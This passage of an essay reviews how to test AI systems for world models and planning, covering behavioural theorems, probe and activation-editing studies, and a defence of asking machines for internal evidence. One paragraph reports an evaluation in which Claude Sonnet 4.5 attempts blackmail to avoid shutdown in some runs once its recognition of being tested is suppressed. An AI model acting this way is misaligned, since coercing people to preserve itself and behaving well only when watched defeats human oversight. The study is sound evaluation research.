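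*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random. The tester then has to know how often the system makes each choice. The failure rate also has to be below 0.5, because a robot that always tossed a coin between the two buttons would achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the gate. The limit on the error is also looser. At depth 201, with *P* = 0.5 and no failures, it rises from 0.05 to 0.073.

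The theorem also holds when the system can't see everything, because the goals have no time limit. A robot in thick fog can wander at random until it reaches the gate and pushes it, and no other method would give it a better chance of success. Its only important decision is still which button to press first, and that depends on how often the gate opens.

This extension leaves two questions open. The goals refer to the real state of the environment, so the robot could achieve one without being able to tell. If they referred only to what the robot observes, and every place looked the same, a perfect robot would need no knowledge of the environment. Cifuentes leaves the question of which probabilities a tester could recover in such cases to future work. The result might also fail if the robot lost points for taking a long time, because wandering at random would then be a poor strategy. Most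 real tasks have some time pressure, and people usually judge success by what they can observe.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. Written out in full, an either-or goal with 100 pushes covers 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sequences of successes and failures. Goals with only two sequences are enough for a deterministic policy. Suppose a perfect robot would rather aim for three failures in a row than one success, but would rather aim for one success than four failures in a row. Then *P*, the chance that a push succeeds, is at most (1 − *P*)³ and at least (1 − *P*)⁴, so two questions place it between 0.28 and 0.32.

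### Encoded information and used information

None of these results depends on how a system produces its choices. They apply to any policy that does well enough, including one stored as a response table. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses it to plan.

A patient reader could reconstruct much of a city's map from a booklet that lists the fastest route between every two addresses, so the booklet contains at least part of a world model. But a courier who looks up a route in it never consults a map. Besides a world model, integrated agency requires the system's predictions to affect its choices.

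Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, cite the theorem but argue for a stronger conclusion, that a system that chooses well in a wide range of circumstances must model the consequences of its actions as it goes along. They consider the objection that the system could look up its actions in a table instead, and reply, much as Shieber did about conversation, that the table would be too large. They add that a system relying on one could only interpolate when it met a new goal. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on limits on storage, which the theorem does not mention. Adlam and colleagues also accept that the difference between interpolating and modelling is a matter of degree.

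The environment in the experiment shows how much storage a model can save over a table. A full description of the environment takes 2,000 numbers. Its 20 states and 5 actions give 100 state-action pairs, so there are 100^10 = 10^20 possible sequences of ten goals of the form "reach this state and take this action there". A table with one row for each sequence, at one byte per row, would fill 100 million one-terabyte drives. That much storage is well within physical limits, but absurd for such a small environment.

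A better-organised store would be much smaller. It could list the action to take in each of the 20 states for each of the 20 possible destinations, which makes 400 entries. With this list and a marker for its place in the sequence, a system could complete any of the 10^20 sequences one goal at a time. This works because the sequences have no deadlines and never require the system to compare probabilities. The list would not be enough for either-or goals, which do require such a comparison.

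But the proof needs only a small set of either-or goals. With 100 attempts per goal, it uses 100 values of *k* for each of the 2,000 transitions, or 200,000 goals. The correct first choice for each goal is one bit, so a developer who knew the goals in advance could store all the answers in 25 kilobytes. If the developer also stored the 400 directions, the system would do as well as possible on every goal in the set. The tester would recover accurate probabilities because the developer had already worked them out. The system would still have no way to handle a goal outside the set, such as "reach the flat within six steps without crossing the bridge".

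### Choosing the goals after the system is fixed

The tester should draw the goals at random after the developer has fixed the system, from a set too large to prepare for. The set should include sequences, either-or choices, deadlines and places to avoid. A planner can use the same 2,000 numbers for all of these, while stored answers to one type of goal are little help with the others.

Richens and colleagues show that the procedure also recovers a mistaken model if the system acts on it consistently. Suppose the gate opens 70% of the time, but the robot's either-or choices imply an estimate of 40%. If the robot plans with that estimate, it should also take detours that a better-informed robot would avoid. The tester can use the recovered model to predict the robot's routes for new goals, including these detours. If the predictions are right, the robot probably uses the same information for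 both kinds of choice. The tester can then tell the robot that someone has oiled the gate, and check that its button presses and routes change together.

Failure is harder to interpret, because a system may have an accurate model but plan badly with it. The procedure can then miss a model that a probe of the system's internal activity would find.

### Changed environments and causal models

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved a related result about systems that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. If a system does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of changes, someone could use its policies to work out an approximate causal model, which describes what influences what. If the system does as well as possible, the causal model is exact.

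*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition that, to keep achieving a result despite disturbances, a system has to account for whatever directly affects the result, whatever affects those things, and so on.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals. Suppose a red light and a lowered barrier always appear together at a level crossing. A robot that has learned how often the pair appears can plan for any goal in that environment without knowing whether the light triggers the barrier or the barrier triggers the light. The probabilities alone don't show which is true. Now suppose an engineer disconnects the light. The barrier will stay up if the light triggers it, but will still come down, without a warning, if the barrier triggers the light. To plan well from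 the first crossing onwards, the robot needs to know which triggers the other.

A test with new goals in the same city could not show whether the robot knows this. Again, once the system can no longer be changed, the tester has to choose a change to the crossing and tell the robot what the engineer did.

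## Checking the behavioural verdict against the system's internals

Suppose a delivery robot has passed every test so far. It takes sensible detours, finds new addresses and recovers from wrong turns. It may do this by predicting where each street leads, or by following thousands of narrow rules it has learned, such as "if the flat is to the north and the road north is open, go north". If both mechanisms would produce the same behaviour in every test the tester can practically run, the tester needs evidence from inside the system. If a simple change to the task would separate them, it is better to try that first, because behaviour is easier to observe and interpret than internals.

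### From a hypothesis to an edit

Researchers who look inside a neural network usually work in four steps. For the robot, they might be:

1. **Form a hypothesis from behaviour.** Perhaps the robot chooses a bridge before it leaves the depot, and this choice guides its later turns.
2. **Read the information.** The tester records the network's internal activity at the depot on many trips, and labels each recording with the bridge the robot later crossed. A probe, which is a small classifier, learns to predict the bridge from the recording. The tester then tries it on new trips.
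3. **Alter the information.** On a trip where the probe predicts the east bridge, the tester changes the activity to the pattern for the west bridge.
4. **Check for the predicted change.** The robot should now drive to the west bridge and from there to the right flat. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect.

Step 2 needs a comparison, because the address alone may be enough to predict the bridge. The tester should train a second probe on only the address and the map. If the second probe predicts the bridge as well as the first, the first may have computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Step 4 needs a specific prediction, because almost any large edit will change what a network does. If the robot drove into a wall, the tester would learn only that the edit had disrupted something.

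### A language model in grid worlds

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, applies both kinds of test to one system, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model read a text map of a grid showing walls, a goal and its own position, reasoned briefly, and chose to move up, down, left or right. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

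The researchers compared each move with the best moves a search algorithm had found. The model's accuracy fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no obstacles to 67% in the densest mazes.

They then rotated the grids, reflected them, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. In 300 pairs of original and altered grids, none of these changes made a significant difference. This is evidence against a habit tied to particular layouts or directions, but not against rules like "if the goal is above and the way is clear, go up", which work equally well in a rotated grid.

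In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it reached the goal in 100% of runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not optimal, 75% went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it still explained how keys open doors.

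They also built grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed the useless key. The model collected the key in 67% of runs, which was not a mistake in itself because doing so didn't lengthen the route. It succeeded in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The behavioural results alone would suggest that the model pursues the goal in its prompt, can complete a necessary subgoal, and is sometimes distracted by objects that usually matter in games. They do not explain why it makes more mistakes on harder grids. It might misread the grid, or read it correctly and plan badly.

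### What the probes found before and after reasoning

To find out, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activity just before it began to reason and just after it finished.

| Information | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each cell contains | About 75% correct | About 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps |
| The next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
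| The next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

The probe recovered a blurred map. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids, but it often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal and was less reliable about walls. After the model had reasoned, the probe recovered the next move more accurately but the layout less accurately. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the surroundings toward the immediate choice. But by then the model has usually settled on a move in its written reasoning, so a probe should be able to find some trace of that move.

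The evidence for longer plans is weaker than it looks. Random guessing would get five moves in a row right only 0.1% of the time, far below the probe's 7.3%. But routes often continue in the same direction. If they did so 60% of the time, a probe that could read only the first move and repeated it would get all five right in 0.415 × 0.6⁴ = 5.4% of cases. The researchers did try to keep the probe from computing a plan of its own by making it predict all the moves at once, and they found that larger probes were not consistently better.

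They also used the decoded maps to look for the cause of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but a wrong move can look right on an inaccurate map by chance. For example, if the goal is diagonally across an open floor, two of the four possible moves are optimal. Conversely, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% (on the largest grids) and 87% (on the smallest) were right on the real one, so the model must have used information about the grid that the probe did not recover.

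The researchers' attempt to alter the information was inconclusive. They made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal, so that each grid had a different correct move. While the model worked on one grid, they replaced some of its activity with activity from its run on the other. Replacing activity at a single layer of the network never changed the move in 456 attempts, while replacing it at all layers at once always did. In a control where both grids had the same correct move, the move stayed the same in all 144 attempts.

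Replacing the activity in every layer at the words that describe the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so its success tells us little about how the model plans. The single-layer edits may have failed because other layers held the same information and compensated, or because the model did not use the information the probe read from the edited layer. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not established a causal link.

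The study also does not test whether the model can keep a record of the situation, which is one component of integrated agency, because the model saw the whole grid at every step. The researchers had first tried hiding the parts of the grid that the model had not yet seen. In that version, both GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps and headed for dead ends they had already found. The researchers left this version for later work because they could not tell whether the models lacked ability or were only weakly pursuing the goal.

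### Changing a plan inside a Sokoban player

A smaller network gives much better evidence of planning. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards. Researchers call this training "model-free" because nobody gives the network a world model, but the network could still learn to predict the consequences of its actions.

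The system's behaviour suggested that it planned ahead. For example, it solved more puzzles when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move, as if it used the time to think. But a system that followed complicated learned rules without planning might also benefit from the extra computation.

Bush and colleagues guessed that, for every square, the network predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Their probes had only 160 parameters each and read the network's activity at a single square. These probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, so the network had probably computed these predictions.

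When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network began with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the network had to wait, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

The researchers then designed puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and added an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. The figures in brackets are for random edits of similar size.

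| Route that the researchers edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 95% (34%) | 90% (30%) | 99% (28%) |
| A box's | 56% (32%) | 73% (31%) | 81% (4%) |

An edit like this is an internal version of closing a bridge. The researchers blocked one route and indicated how the other began, but the network had to complete that second route and solve the puzzle. Its success is strong evidence that these predictions guided its actions. The strategies that imitate planning in the two-step task would fail such a test because they contain no prediction of where an action leads.

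Several of the random edits sent the network the long way about 30% of the time, so disruption alone explains some of the successes, especially for boxes at layer 1. The researchers made the 200 puzzles of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so the puzzles were less varied than 200 separate designs would have been. The experiment connects prediction to choice in one game, but because the network's goal never changed, it does not show that the network could use the same predictions for a different purpose.

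### Correct sums from many narrow rules

Looking inside a network can also reveal that a general ability is made up of narrow ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models, including Meta's Llama 3, answered problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. They found that the models had neither stored the answers nor learned something like the method children learn at school.

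In the later layers of the smaller Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active in subtraction problems when the answer was between 150 and 180, and made those answers slightly more likely. Others responded to even numbers, or to answers with a certain remainder after division.

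Rules this crude can still identify an exact answer if there are enough of them. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours even numbers, and a third favours numbers with a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three. A fourth rule, favouring numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, leaves only 158, the correct answer.

To check whether the model relied on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. When the model made mistakes, it had relevant rules, but they gave the correct answer too little support.

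A tester who gave the model only sums from its usual range might well have concluded that it used a general method. But Nikankin and colleagues warn that, because they chose the types of rule themselves, they may have imposed categories that make sense to people. They also studied models that treat a number like 226 as one unit, and a model that processes it digit by digit might work differently.

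Later researchers have found more structure. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions and lists several competing accounts of how language models do basic arithmetic. In one, a model estimates the rough size of the answer along one pathway and works out the last digit along another. Researchers still do not agree on which account is right.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models used many of the same neurons for a calculation whether it appeared in symbols, in a word problem or in Python code. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, copying the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may have contained the answer,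 since a probe could already read the answer in the layers the activity came from. Even so, the overlap shows that narrow rules can be shared across formats, so a system built from such rules may be more integrated than the word "narrow" suggests.

### Shared representations in Claude

Another question about integration is whether many processes in a large model use the same piece of information. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated this at Anthropic, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared "workspace" that many brain processes can read.

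For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern of internal activity would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to say that word now or later. They could then see which words were strongly represented at a given moment, even if the model never said them, and could replace one word's pattern with another's.

For example, they gave the model incomplete sentences about France's capital, language and continent. When they replaced the representation of France with that of China, using the same edit each time, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They ran 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words. The edit produced the intended answer in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in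 some other way, or the method may not find the right patterns for them.

The same kind of edit can change a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a second line that ended in "coming fight". It already strongly represented the word "fight" before it began that line. When the researchers replaced this representation with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, as one would expect if the model was writing toward a planned ending. This is a single example, but the researchers also tested 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, such as identifying the animal that spins webs before giving its number of legs. When they swapped the intermediate idea for another, the model gave the answer that matched the new idea in 70% of cases.

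They then removed the ten most active word patterns at each point in the text, except for words the model was about to output. With the most extensive version of this edit, the model's accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. It still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance in mathematics fell less if it could write out its working, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

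These are good reasons to think that the model can use one representation for many purposes within a single answer, but much weaker evidence of integrated agency as a whole. The fact that one edit changes the answers to three questions about a country does not show whether the model keeps a goal over a long task, updates its record when something unexpected happens, or corrects its own errors. Most of the France-type swaps also failed at normal strength. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has everything the neuroscientific theory attributes to the brain, and they take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

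One of their experiments shows that behavioural tests can mislead when the model recognises that it is being tested. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an office assistant and learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it said that it was probably being tested. When the researchers removed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Its good behaviour in the original runs therefore depended partly on recognising the test, although it still did not attempt blackmail in most of the edited runs.

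### Unused information, unnatural states and closed weights

A probe can find information that the system does not use for the task in question. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and found the word "Spanish" strongly represented whatever the task. They then replaced that representation with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A tester who has read a goal from a system's activity therefore still has to show that altering the goal's representation changes the actions in question.

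Edits have a different weakness, because they can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself, where it may behave strangely. In the blackmail experiment, patterns for words like "experiment" and "false" probably have uses besides recognising a test, and removing them may have affected the model's judgement in other ways. Copying activity from a real run, as in the grid-world study, reduces this risk but can still create combinations that never occur naturally. Random edits of the same size help to measure how much disruption alone changes behaviour. The best protection is to predict a result that disruption alone would be unlikely to produce, such as a Sokoban player completing the puzzle by another route.

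An edit that has no effect is also weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, since the network may store it in several places. The tester can make the edit at several layers at once, but the more activity the edit replaces, the less it reveals about which part mattered.

Many testers cannot use any of these methods, because companies often keep the weights of their best models private. Gurnee and colleagues could examine Claude because they had access to it. People outside the company can apply the method to open models, and a blog post called *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. But results from an open model do not establish how a closed one works. An outside tester could write down the hypothesis, the edit and the predicted change in advance, then ask the company to run the experiment. The tester would still have to trust the company to use the model it sells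 and to report any failures.

### Is it a double standard?

We attribute plans and goals to other people without examining their brains. If a stranger took the same detours as the delivery robot, we would not need a brain scan to conclude that she had planned them. It can therefore seem unfair to demand internal evidence only from machines. As Block argued with his Martian example, an unfamiliar mechanism is not in itself a reason to deny that a system has an ability.

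The usual reply is that people share a known biology. I know that I sometimes plan my routes, and the stranger has the same kind of brain, which developed in much the same way. So we have a good deal of indirect evidence about her internals before we watch her find her way. We have no such evidence about a new AI system, and its designers may have trained it on far more descriptions of detours than anyone could read in a lifetime.

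This difference need not involve a double standard. Suppose the odds that a stranger can plan are 100 to 1 before the test, while the odds for the machine are 1 to 4. If both pass a test that multiplies the odds by 10, they rise to 1,000 to 1 for the stranger and 2.5 to 1 for the machine. The same rule applies to both, but we need more evidence about the machine to be equally confident that it can plan. Some of that evidence could come from better behavioural tests.

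The reply would be unfair if it required a machine to have a brain like ours. The Sokoban network seems to search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, which few people would do. But integrated agency depends on whether the network's predictions affect its choices, and the edits suggest that they do. A tester who asks for internal evidence should be as willing to count it in a system's favour as against it.

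Shared biology is a good reason to believe that a person can plan, but not that she planned on a particular occasion. For example, a commuter who sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday and finds herself driving to the office has acted from habit, like the overtrained rats in the devaluation tests.
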